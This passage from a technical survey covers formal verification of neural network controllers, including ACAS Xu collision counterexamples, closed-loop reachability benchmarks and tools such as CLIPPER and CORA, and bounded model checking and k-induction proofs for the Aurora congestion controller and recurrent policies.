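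The objection would no longer apply if aircraft flew with the rounding step installed, which Bak and Tran suggest as a possible route to certification. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table, so it would be easier to check but would usually perform slightly worse.

The collisions in Bak and Tran's 2022 study are a reason to distrust the networks it tested, but they don't show that the equipment is unsafe. Those networks are a compressed version of an early prototype, and the study tested nothing built to RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020). Work on the equipment continues. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026), Reliable Robotics flew tests of the ACAS X algorithm with remote pilots and simulated aircraft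 while the US aviation regulator was finalising its certification standards.

### What has followed

*CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a project that aims to make the rounding approach practical for other control systems with few inputs. Teuber and colleagues, whose control-envelope method needs no rounding, split the vertical avoidance problem into cases according to the previous advisory. They proved that the networks never cause a collision when that advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For each of the other six advisories, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of the input space that contain unsafe decisions.

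In one of these failures, the network advises a climb, then reverses to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The proofs hold only if the intruder stays in level flight, and the analysis ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures even for the two advisories that had passed.

### Why ideal assumptions favour the counterexample

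Bak and Tran's model leaves out the gusts, sensor errors, slow responses and turning intruders of real flight. This makes it an under-approximation, a model with only some of the behaviours of the real system. Its results must be read in the opposite way to those of an over-approximation. A collision in the model points to one that could really happen, but a "safe" verdict does not cover the behaviours the model omits.

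Noise and pilot error cannot explain the collisions, because the ownship had perfect information and followed every advisory. The intruder also did nothing unexpected, so the collisions are strong evidence against the networks.

However, a real aircraft needs time to bank into a turn, so it cannot reproduce a modelled encounter exactly. A counterexample is more convincing if small changes would still end in a collision. When the intruder approached from behind, the two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot limit. In the encounter at 964.1 feet per second, they were 498.5 feet apart when their vertical separation ran out, so a tiny change could have left them outside the limit.

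The proof for fast aircraft is much weaker evidence about real flight, since any of the omitted conditions could cause a collision. It can miss collisions even within the model, because it checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer every second. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could fly through it between checks.

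For this reason, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) had called an earlier analysis not totally sound. Its forward method covers every instant between decisions, but the paper applies it to a narrower problem with fixed speeds and a period of 20 seconds. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend their own method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) later dealt with controllers that act continuously, using a taxiing aircraft as its example.

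### An intruder that reacts

In Bak and Tran's model, the ownship's turns affect its own next input, but the intruder never responds to the ownship. Clavière and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a "degraded mode", because the intruder makes no attempt to avoid a collision. A reacting intruder might make the encounter safer, as that term suggests, but it could also turn the same way as the ownship and cancel out the manoeuvre.

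A useful guarantee has to limit the intruder's behaviour without specifying it completely. Bak and Tran point out that the system can be unsafe if the intruder is faster and deliberately tries to collide.

Julian and Kochenderfer did this in 2019 with simpler networks and fixed speeds. Their model lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction. The ownship's response to an advisory can also vary, so a "weak left" may be a turn of 1 to 2 degrees per second. They proved their systems safe with limits of this kind, then relaxed the limits until the proof failed. They also showed how to include pilot delay and sensor error.

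A proof that covers every permitted turn holds whatever the intruder's reason for turning, so it also covers an intruder that reacts, as long as its reactions stay within the limits. But an intruder carrying the same system would make strong turns of 2 to 4 degrees per second, well beyond the model's limit of 1 degree per second. Allowing such turns would cover two equipped aircraft, but it would also admit hostile manoeuvres that neither system would command, and the proof might fail because of them.

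### When checking agents separately is not enough

Suppose two robots face each other in the same lane of a two-lane corridor, with one empty cell between them. Each follows the rule "if another robot is ahead in your lane, move diagonally forward into the other lane". If one robot follows the rule while the other drives straight on or stands still, they pass safely, so a separate proof for each robot succeeds. If both follow the rule, they move into the same cell and collide.

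Each proof assumed that the other robot would not react, which is false when both robots use the rule. The same can happen to aircraft that satisfy property φ₃, which requires a turn when an intruder is close ahead. If two aircraft meet head-on and one turns left while the other turns right, both move to the same side.

A shared convention can solve the problem. If both robots always keep to their own right, one changes lane and the other stays in its lane. Each robot's proof can then assume that the other keeps right, as long as a separate proof shows that it does. This approach is called *assume/guarantee* reasoning, and *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies it to teams of learning agents.

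Marzari and colleagues propose that a cooperative team has a violation if at least one agent's own policy can produce an unsafe output. Under this definition, engineers can check the agents separately and in parallel, and the team is as safe as its worst agent. But if "unsafe" means driving straight at a robot in the same lane, both corridor robots pass the check and still collide. The survey lists as open the general question of when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

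One alternative is to analyse the agents together, as *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) does for several agents with memory in an uncertain environment. This is difficult because the number of joint states grows very quickly with the number of agents.

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) checks the agents in pairs. It includes both agents' policies and works backwards from a collision to compute a set that contains every position of one agent relative to the other from which the pair could collide one step later. If all the positions in that set already count as collisions, two agents that don't start in a collision can never collide. The same argument applies at each step, so the guarantee has no time limit.

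The check for a pair allows the other agents to be anywhere in the permitted region, so the whole team is safe if every pair passes. This is a sufficient but demanding condition for the survey's question. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and checking each pair took between 200 and 320 seconds in the experiments.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on two moving agents that they had trained to imitate a standard avoidance algorithm. The networks copied the algorithm closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, but the pair failed the check, and simulations confirmed that the agents could collide. The method computed a larger danger region than two million simulations found. The difference may include real collisions that the simulations missed, as well as spurious ones caused by the method's over-approximation.

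For pairs that fail, the agents can still use the danger region while they are moving. A calculation that takes about 1.4 milliseconds per pair shows whether a collision is possible at the next step. One step of warning may not be enough to avoid it, so Dong and colleagues also computed danger regions up to five steps ahead.

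## Control benchmarks: how links between time steps are kept or lost

Bak and Tran searched backwards from a collision, while most tools that verify a neural network controller over many steps work forwards from the starting states. Let R₀ be the set of starting states and f be one pass around the loop between network and environment. The forward reachable set at step t + 1 is Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ), which contains the next state of every state in Rₜ.

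These sets soon become too complicated to compute exactly, so tools compute a larger set R̂ₜ at each step. If R̂ₜ contains Rₜ and each step's calculation leaves out no possible next state, then R̂ₜ₊₁ contains Rₜ₊₁, and so on up to the horizon. The proof succeeds if none of these over-approximations overlaps the unsafe states and, where the system has to reach a goal, one of them lies entirely inside the goal set.

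Whether a proof succeeds depends on how much larger R̂ₜ is than Rₜ. Any excess at one step enters the calculation of the next, which may enlarge it. Much of the excess arises because the calculation treats related quantities as unrelated.

### The link between state and action

Suppose the next state is x + u, the controller network outputs u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. Then x halves at every step. A tool that analyzes the network separately from the environment finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then adds the two ranges as though x and u were unrelated, the next state appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The value 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x = 1.

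| Step | Largest x, link ignored | Largest x, link kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.03 |

Both columns give sound bounds, since x never exceeds either figure. But the calculation that ignores the link between time steps cannot prove that x stays below 2, and it makes a controller that settles down appear to diverge.

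Some early closed-loop methods worked roughly in this way. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, pointed out that a controller would rarely apply both extremes of its range in the same state. They took the linear bounds that verifiers use within a single network and kept them as functions of the observation. Suppose a network's output is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, so its magnitude is at most 0.6. After five steps the bound is 0.225.

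Their method applies to linear dynamics and allows bounded errors in both the motion and the measurements. They also divided the starting set into pieces and analysed each separately, which tightens the linear bounds. With this splitting, their results were ten times less conservative than the previous best method's and took half the computing time.

### The link between coordinates

Everett and colleagues enclose the states at each step in a box, or in another flat-sided shape whose face directions are fixed in advance, and start the next step from that shape. This can lose the relationship between coordinates.

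If a square turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size, it stands on a corner after one turn, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the calculation keeps only this box, the next step rotates the box and encloses it in a still larger one. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are (√2)⁸ = 16 times as long and its area is 256 times as large.

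Researchers call this growth "wrapping". It can happen even when each step is calculated as tightly as a box allows, and it particularly affects vehicles and oscillating machines because their states rotate.

### Carrying the starting state through the calculation

Both losses disappear in these examples if the calculation keeps the starting state as a symbol. A starting point in the square is (a, b), with a and b each between −1 and 1. One turn gives ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and a second gives (−b, a). After eight turns the formula is (a, b) again. At any step, the tool can compute a box to compare with the unsafe states, then continue from the formula instead of the box.

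Real dynamics and networks contain curves, so the formulas need error terms. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the error. A polynomial zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + Σ (product of powers of α₁, …, αₚ) gᵢ + Σ βⱼ hⱼ

where c is the centre, the gᵢ and hⱼ are fixed vectors, and every α and β ranges from −1 to 1. Several coordinates can contain the same α, which records how they depend on each other. Each β varies independently and usually covers an error.

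For the network that is always within 0.1 of −0.5x, one step gives 0.5α + 0.1β₁, and the next gives 0.25α + 0.05β₁ + 0.1β₂. The controller shrinks old errors along with the state, but every step adds a new term. A large network can add hundreds of terms per step, and multiplying terms together creates even more. Tools therefore merge the smaller terms into an independent error, which saves time but again discards some of the links between time steps.

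Linear bounds are an alternative that requires less computation. They limit each coordinate from above and below by a linear function of the starting state, such as 0.3a − 0.2b + 0.1, which graphics processors can compute quickly. A straight line fits a strongly curved function badly over a wide range, so these methods often have to divide the range into pieces.

Polynomials can also fit badly. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, for inputs from −4 to 4. Its Taylor series centred at 0 converges only for inputs within π of 0, and beyond that, extra terms eventually make the fit worse. The error of the degree-10 Taylor polynomial reaches 3.46, although the sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial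 of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole range instead of one point, has an error of at most 0.00044.

The improvement in closed loop was much smaller. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets 2% to 22% wider than the Taylor version could on most of the non-polynomial test systems, and up to 67% wider on one. The two versions share the other losses in the calculation, which soon dominate. But a small gain sometimes decides whether the specification can be proved. On one oscillator, with a starting set chosen to lie between the two methods' limits, the Taylor version's enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the specification.

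### The benchmarks and CLIPPER

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop verification tools, has a category for neural network controllers called AINNCS. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 12 benchmarks and five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of those tools on the same benchmarks. The networks are small, with no more than a thousand neurons. Many were trained to imitate another controller, but the spacecraft docking controller and one of the two robot navigation controllers were trained with reinforcement learning.

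*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented a tool called CLIPPER and tested it on nine of the 12 benchmarks. Some of the nine have more than one controller, so there were 12 instances in total.

CLIPPER represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and the dynamics for every time step. It places linear bounds on each nonlinear operation and passes them through the graph. If the result is too loose, it applies branch-and-bound, which can split the input region, individual neurons, or the state at an intermediate time step. Splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states into the same number of pieces, but took somewhat longer.

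On these benchmarks CLIPPER never chose to split a neuron. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, and in the initial pass only seven of them could be either active or inactive. Most of the looseness came from the bounds on the dynamics, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

CLIPPER has two modes, which keep different links:

- **Concrete mode** encloses the states in a new box at every step. It bounds each coordinate of the next state with the network and dynamics together, so it keeps the link between state and action within a step. On the example with u = −0.5x it would get 0.03 after five steps. But it discards the links between coordinates and across time, so the box around the rotating square would still grow 16 times.
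- **Symbolic mode** writes the bounds at each step in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which keeps those links. It is still approximate, because it has to know the range over which each curved function needs a bound. It takes these ranges from a concrete pass, so very loose boxes lead to loose symbolic bounds as well.

Concrete mode is the default, and symbolic mode tightens the sets at the steps where the check fails. Akinwande and colleagues do not break down the main results by mode, so the benchmark scores don't show how much the links between time steps contributed.

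### What the tools solved

CLIPPER was compared with five other tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the dynamics. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics, and immrax uses interval analysis. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify turn the loop into optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. They therefore work only with ReLU networks and become slow as the problem grows.

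The times below are in seconds. The last four specifications are false for the system tested, so "solved" means only that the tool finished computing the reachable sets.

| Instance | State variables | Simulated time | CLIPPER | CORA | Other tools that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 0.5 | 60.4 | immrax, OvertPoly, OVERTVerify |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 s | 0.7 | 2.0 | immrax, OvertPoly, OVERTVerify |
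| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 79.1 | 13.3 | OvertPoly, OVERTVerify |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 3.5 | Inconclusive | immrax, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 6 s | 865.1 | 265.1 | None |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 6 s | 105.5 | 7.4 | None |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | None |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | None |
| TORA 2 (false) | 4 | 5 s | 0.3 | 17.3 | immrax, CROWN-Reach |
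| TORA 3 (false) | 4 | 5 s | 0.1 | 1.4 | immrax, CROWN-Reach |
| Single pendulum (false) | 2 | 1 s | 0.2 | 0.7 | All four |
| Airplane (false) | 12 | 2 s | 14.6 | Inconclusive | immrax |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances and CORA solved eight. Of the eight specifications that hold, CLIPPER certified six and CORA certified five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason, because the states in these tasks rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER returns every reachable set as a box.

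The two navigation controllers show that training can make a network easier to verify. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the second with adversarial training that updates the network using whole sets of possible inputs instead of single points. CLIPPER certified the second about eight times faster than the first, and CORA about 36 times faster.

The ranking applies only to a discrete-time version of the benchmarks. In the continuous-time competition of 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 11 of the same 12 instances, including the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code for their comparison, in which it solved only four. They attribute CORA's failures on attitude control and the airplane to the amount of computation its method needs for systems with many state variables. This explanation doesn't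 fit well with the competition results, where CORA verified attitude control in about 5 seconds and the 12-variable quadrotor in 33.

### What Euler steps leave out

The original benchmarks describe continuous motion through equations of the form ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. To obtain a discrete-time system, Akinwande and colleagues used the competition's standard conversion, forward Euler integration:

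x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

The formula assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step, so the guarantee doesn't cover the error from that assumption or anything that happens between steps. Xie and Alanwar explain how to cover both. At every step, the tool adds a set that covers the difference between the exact motion and the approximate step, then computes another enclosure that covers all the moments within the step.

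Without these additions, the Euler system can behave quite differently from the continuous one. The appendix to Akinwande and colleagues' paper gives the equations and starting sets for the four false specifications but does not explain why they fail. Simple arithmetic shows why two of them do.

TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside it, and the network controls the arm. If p is the cart's position and v its velocity, then ṗ = v and v̇ = −p + 0.1 sin θ, where θ is the arm's angle. Without the small push from the arm, the exact motion keeps p² + v² constant. An Euler step of length h gives

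(p + hv)² + (v − hp)² = (1 + h²)(p² + v²)

so the swing grows at every step. TORA 2 and 3 use h = 0.5, which makes the swing about three times as large after ten steps. The arm can change the cart's velocity by only 0.05 per step, far too little to compensate. The cart misses the goal at all ten steps whatever the network does. In continuous time, all four tools in the 2026 competition proved that both controllers reach it.

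The appendix lists a time step of one second for TORA 1, but by the same arithmetic, the cart would then leave the safe region by the third step under any controller. Five tools certified the benchmark as safe, so the experiment may have used a shorter step than the one listed.

The pendulum's controller must bring the angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this in continuous time for a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its action in between. The controller fails with Euler steps. It also fails in immrax, which models a network that updates its action continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already noted that this difference in modelling changed the results for the pendulum and for attitude control. The pendulum's controller evidently passes with little margin,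 since such small changes in timing reverse the result.

Only the airplane fails in both versions. JuliaReach found a violation within 0.7 seconds with every variable starting at its highest permitted value. Three of the four false specifications are therefore false only because of the change to Euler steps. An Euler system can also hide a failure, because it can miss behaviours of the continuous system as well as add new ones.

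### What a certified result guarantees

CLIPPER's guarantee for the unicycle, a simple model of a car, is typical. The starting positions fill a square 0.05 units wide, and the heading and speed vary by 0.01. The modelled car reaches the goal region within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds each, from every such start and under every acceleration disturbance of up to 0.0001. The guarantee covers the worst case, so it has no probability or confidence level.

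The unicycle is the only one of the 12 instances that includes a disturbance. Proofs for the other 11 assume that the equations and measurements are exactly right, so they don't cover a slightly heavier car, a delayed signal or a noisy sensor unless someone adds it to the model.

The guarantee depends on whether the disturbance can change during a run, as well as on its size. CLIPPER allows a different disturbance at every step, while JuliaReach treats the disturbance as an unknown constant throughout the run, so its proof covers a steady push on the car but not one that keeps changing direction.

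The horizons range from one second for the pendulum to 40 seconds for the spacecraft, and the proofs do not cover later times. Proving a property for all future times usually requires a different kind of argument, such as the invariants that Teuber and colleagues used.

### Why "inconclusive" does not mean "unsafe"

A result may be inconclusive only because the over-approximation is too loose. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach could not prove that the quadrotor reaches and holds the right altitude, but CORA proved it for the same controller and starting states. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the range of each varying starting coordinate 100 times smaller. CROWN-Reach proved the property for the full starting set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, which took 58 minutes.

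Xie and Alanwar compared three methods on six closed-loop cases in which 50,000 simulated trajectories had all been safe. Interval arithmetic proved none of the cases safe, the Taylor version proved three and the Chebyshev version proved five. The systems were identical, so the different results came entirely from the methods.

CLIPPER's goal check can also be inconclusive because it requires the whole reachable set to be inside the goal at the same step. If half the trajectories pass through the goal at step 8 and the rest at step 9, every trajectory reaches it, but the check can still fail.

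Before attempting a proof, CORA runs random simulations to look for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats that run with a set-based calculation because ordinary simulation is not sound.

The docking spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. No tool in the competition has proved that the controller does this over the full range of starting velocities, or found a violation. JuliaReach proved it for half the range. Simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable sets grow uncontrollably over the 40 seconds.

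## Congestion control and recurrent networks: policies that act on histories

In the control benchmarks, equations give the next state, and the controller can usually read the state directly. A computer sending data over the internet, however, cannot observe the queues along the route or the other senders that share them. This is called partial observability, because the observation leaves out parts of the state that affect what happens next. Designers often compensate by giving the policy a history of observations, since a series of delays can reveal a growing queue when a single delay cannot. A proof about such a policy has to address which histories can occur.

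### A controller that reads its last ten measurements

Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast a computer sends data. If it sends too fast, packets wait in queues or get lost. If it sends too slowly, it wastes capacity. Aurora is a congestion controller that Jay and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 2019. After each change of rate, it records three statistics:

- **Latency gradient:** whether the delay is rising or falling.
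- **Latency ratio:** the recent delay divided by the lowest delay so far, which is never below 1.
- **Sending ratio:** the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive, also never below 1.

Aurora's network reads the last ten sets of statistics, 30 numbers in all, and outputs one number. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

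*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduces the tool whiRL and applies it to Aurora and two other systems. The original Aurora used an activation function that many verifiers cannot handle, so the team retrained it with ReLUs. The new network has only 48 hidden neurons and earned similar rewards. The Aurora results apply to this variant, and the team warns that a complete system may also have hand-written rules that override the network.

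### Copying the network once per step

Bounded model checking checks whether a system can go wrong within k steps. whiRL makes k copies of the policy network, one per step, and joins them into a larger network that an ordinary verifier can analyse. The verifier searches for k inputs that meet three conditions: the first is a permitted starting state, each later one is a possible successor of the one before, and at least one is bad. If no such inputs exist, the system cannot go wrong within k steps. Aurora should work from any starting point, so every possible window of measurements counts as a permitted starting state.

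From one window to the next, each reading shifts one place and only the last is new, much as with the Turtlebot's lidar readings after a turn. whiRL includes this overlap as a constraint.

A toy controller shows why the constraint matters. Its window holds two delay readings, older first, each either low or high. It cuts its rate only when the window is (low, high), meaning that the delay has just risen. It can never cut twice in a row, because the window after (low, high) has to start with "high", and the controller doesn't cut on (high, low) or (high, high).

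Without the constraint, the verifier can put (low, high) after (low, high) and report two cuts in a row. No real history looks like this, because the same measurement would have to be high in the first window and low in the second. The constraint also reduces the search over five Aurora windows from 150 free numbers to 42, because the windows overlap.

### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four requirements for Aurora. "Excellent conditions" means all ten readings show a steady delay within 1% of the minimum and no lost packets. "Heavy loss" means the delays meet the same standard but at most half the packets arrive, as can happen on a link that drops packets instead of queueing them.

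| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. In lasting excellent conditions, Aurora eventually changes its rate | No violation for k up to 10 |
| 2. In lasting excellent conditions, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Violation at k = 2 |
| 3. Under heavy loss, Aurora lowers its rate at once | Violation at k = 1 |
| 4. Under lasting heavy loss, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | No violation for k up to 8, then no answer within 24 hours |

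Three of these requirements contain the word "eventually", so no single state can violate them. whiRL therefore searches for a loop, a sequence of windows that starts and ends with the same window and never includes the desired action. The system can repeat such a loop forever. This search misses violations that never repeat exactly.

Requirement 1 is weak because only an output of exactly zero violates it. A network that lowers its rate slightly at every step would pass. Aurora does much the same in the violation of requirement 2, where it keeps slowing down under excellent conditions until it reaches the lowest possible rate and stays there.

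The team also ran the checks during training. Requirements 1 and 4 already passed after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two failed throughout. More training of the same kind would probably not have fixed them.

### From a few steps to all steps

Bounded model checking up to step k cannot rule out a violation at step k + 1. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added k-induction, which can rule out violations beyond step k.

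The toy controller is an example of this idea. The argument that it never cuts twice in a row starts from any window, not just the first one in a run, so it applies to every pair of successive steps, however long the run lasts.

To prove by k-induction that a bad state never occurs, the verifier first shows that none occurs in the first k steps. It then shows that k good states in a row are never followed by a bad one, wherever the sequence starts. Together, these results rule out a first bad state, because it would have to come after the first k steps and so follow k good states. When k is 1, the good states form an inductive invariant (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*), like the one in the car-following example.

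For an "eventually" requirement, let G(x) mean that the desired action happens in state x, and let T(x, x′) mean that x′ can follow x. The verifier looks for states x₁ to xₖ such that

T(x₁, x₂), …, T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) all hold and G(x₁), …, G(xₖ) are all false.

If there are none, every k consecutive steps include the desired action, so it keeps happening for as long as the run continues. If there are some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach x₁ or the desired action may come one step later. The tool then increases k and tries again, alternating with bounded model checking to look for a real violation.

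Amir, Schapira and Katz proved requirement 4 with k = 5, which means that if heavy loss persists, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. The proof took about four and a half hours and covers runs of any length. The earlier search had covered eight steps and was inconclusive.

Amir, Schapira and Katz also report a proof, completed in a few seconds with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This conflicts with the earlier paper, in which Eliyahu and colleagues found a violation of the same property, requirement 2. The two results cannot both be right for the same network, because the loop in which Aurora keeps slowing down contains two successive steps without an increase, and the k-induction query would have found them. Amir, Schapira and Katz say the first tool could not verify either of their two properties, which fits requirement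 1 better, but their appendix explicitly requires a positive output. The two papers may have used different trained networks, or one may misstate the property. Until someone resolves this, the proof is poor evidence that Aurora speeds up when it should.

The same tool gave clearer results for two other systems. Pensieve is a policy that picks the resolution of each piece of a streamed video. It should avoid high resolutions on a slow connection, and whiRL had found no violation of this requirement but had not proved that it holds. Amir, Schapira and Katz proved with k = 1 that Pensieve does not pick the highest resolution when each four-second piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, should wait when the cluster is full, and whiRL had found cases in which it doesn't. The later study proved that if all the queued jobs are identical,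 DeepRM always prefers starting the second one to waiting, whatever the readings of cluster usage, so the failures whiRL had found were not rare exceptions.

The later study also trained several Aurora networks on the same data until they earned similar rewards, then looked for lossy conditions in which each one fails to slow down. Despite their similar rewards, the networks failed under different conditions. Some failed only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while for others the failures depended on how large the ratios were.

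### Consistent histories in a network that can do anything

Overlapping windows preserve the dependence between time steps, but they don't model how the network responds to the policy. Suppose that on a real link, a cut by the toy controller always clears the queue, so the next reading is low. Because every rise in delay triggers a cut, the delay is never high twice in a row unless a run begins with two high readings.

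A model in which the network may return any reading at any time allows (low, high) to lead to (high, high), so the verifier reports a violation. The windows overlap correctly, but the cut had no effect on the delay. Conversely, a model could make every cut lower the delay and still let (high, high) follow (low, low), because nothing forces consecutive windows to agree on the reading they share.

How to represent uncertainty is also a separate choice. For a step without a cut, the model could allow either reading, give a high reading a probability of 10%, or calculate the reading from an equation. A model can therefore represent temporal dependence, feedback or uncertainty well and the others poorly.

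The Aurora model keeps the history windows consistent and treats the network's response as nondeterministic, but it leaves out most of the feedback. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the policy's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry of the history, but none of Aurora's three statistics is a sending rate, and the model's definition has no equation for how a change of rate affects delay or loss. Their Pensieve model includes more of the feedback, because the next input has to record the resolution the policy just picked, but it does not derive the download time from an explicit model of the connection.

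This makes a proof more general, because a network that can do anything includes every real network, with any amount of competing traffic. The proof of requirement 4 therefore doesn't depend on a model of the internet being right. But it guarantees only that Aurora will keep lowering its rate from time to time if heavy loss persists, not that the loss will end. Proving that would require a model of how the loss changes when Aurora slows down, and of how much other traffic there is.

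Counterexamples need more caution. The violation of requirement 2 is believable, because the network would probably stay uncongested as the sender kept slowing down. The violation of requirement 3 is less certain, because it needs ten consecutive readings in which at least half the packets fail to arrive, and a controller that responded well to the first few might never encounter such a window. The neural network's output for that window is still wrong, but the check does not show that Aurora can reach it.

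### Properties over broad input ranges

Some of whiRL's conditions are very narrow, such as a delay within 1% of the minimum. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) aimed to cover much more of the input space in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. They describe earlier work as checking properties around fixed inputs, which is slightly unfair to the Aurora study, where the sending ratio could take any value from 2 upwards.

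Their properties compare two decisions by the same policy π, one for an input x and one for a slightly different input x + s:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in the range and every permitted change s.

Here f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the largest acceptable difference. In a robustness property, every input can change by a small amount, while in a monotonicity property only certain inputs change, and only in one direction. For example, if a larger share of packets arrives, Aurora should not switch from raising its rate to lowering it.

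The team's tool, diffRL, uses two copies of the network to represent two possible inputs at the same moment, so each check covers a single decision. In whiRL, two copies represent two successive moments.

The Aurora network in this study reads three sets of statistics instead of ten, so it has nine inputs. It outputs the average of a normal distribution, from which Aurora draws its change of rate at random. A violation means that a change of at most 0.01 in the inputs moves this average from at least 0.25 to −0.25 or less, or the reverse. Zangooei and colleagues tested one robustness property and two monotonicity properties with three solvers, allowing ten minutes per query:

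| Share of each input's range | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 70% | All three properties hold | All three hold | All three hold |
| 100% | Violations of all three | No answer | No answer |

The first row covers only a small part of the input space. Restricting nine inputs to 70% of their ranges leaves 0.7⁹ of the volume, or about 4%, and excludes the extremes, which include the best and worst network conditions. A user who stopped at 70% would have believed that all three properties held.

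Some of the violations in the other systems were large. In a policy that divides wireless capacity among groups of users, a change of 0.001 in the inputs raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. The study also found that smaller networks can be easier to verify and perform about as well. Halving the width of Pensieve's layers left its rewards almost unchanged and reduced the number of undecided queries for one property by about 45%.

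Aurora and Pensieve both take histories as input, and a broad range of inputs includes histories that their own actions would make rare or impossible. A "safe" verdict still holds, as with any over-approximation. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the ranges to exclude a counterexample that looks unrealistic, but this needs care because it can also exclude real histories.

### Memory without a fixed window

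Aurora forgets a measurement after ten steps. A recurrent neural network can retain information for much longer, because it has a memory that it updates at every step. This memory, the hidden state, is a list of numbers. In the simplest design, the new hidden state is

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, Wₓ, Wₕ and b are values learned in training, and σ is usually a nonlinear function. The policy chooses its action from hₜ, so an observation can influence decisions long after it has passed.

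Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2019 how to verify such policies by unrolling them. They copied the network once per step and fed the memory from each copy into the next, much as whiRL copies Aurora. For a fixed number of steps, the result is an ordinary feedforward network that computes exactly the same outputs, so an existing verifier can check it.

The disadvantage of unrolling is that it makes the network larger. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. With 16 memory units, ten steps add 144 nodes and a thousand steps add 15,984. According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, the method of Akintunde and colleagues handles only a single agent and properties with a time limit, though Hosseini and Lomuscio later extended it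 to safety properties without a time limit.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) replaced the continuous memory with a finite number of memory states, which produces a finite-state controller. This controller is essentially a table that gives an action and the next memory state for each memory state and observation. The controller and a finite model of the environment together form a finite system, which standard methods can analyse over runs of any length, without the step limit of unrolling.

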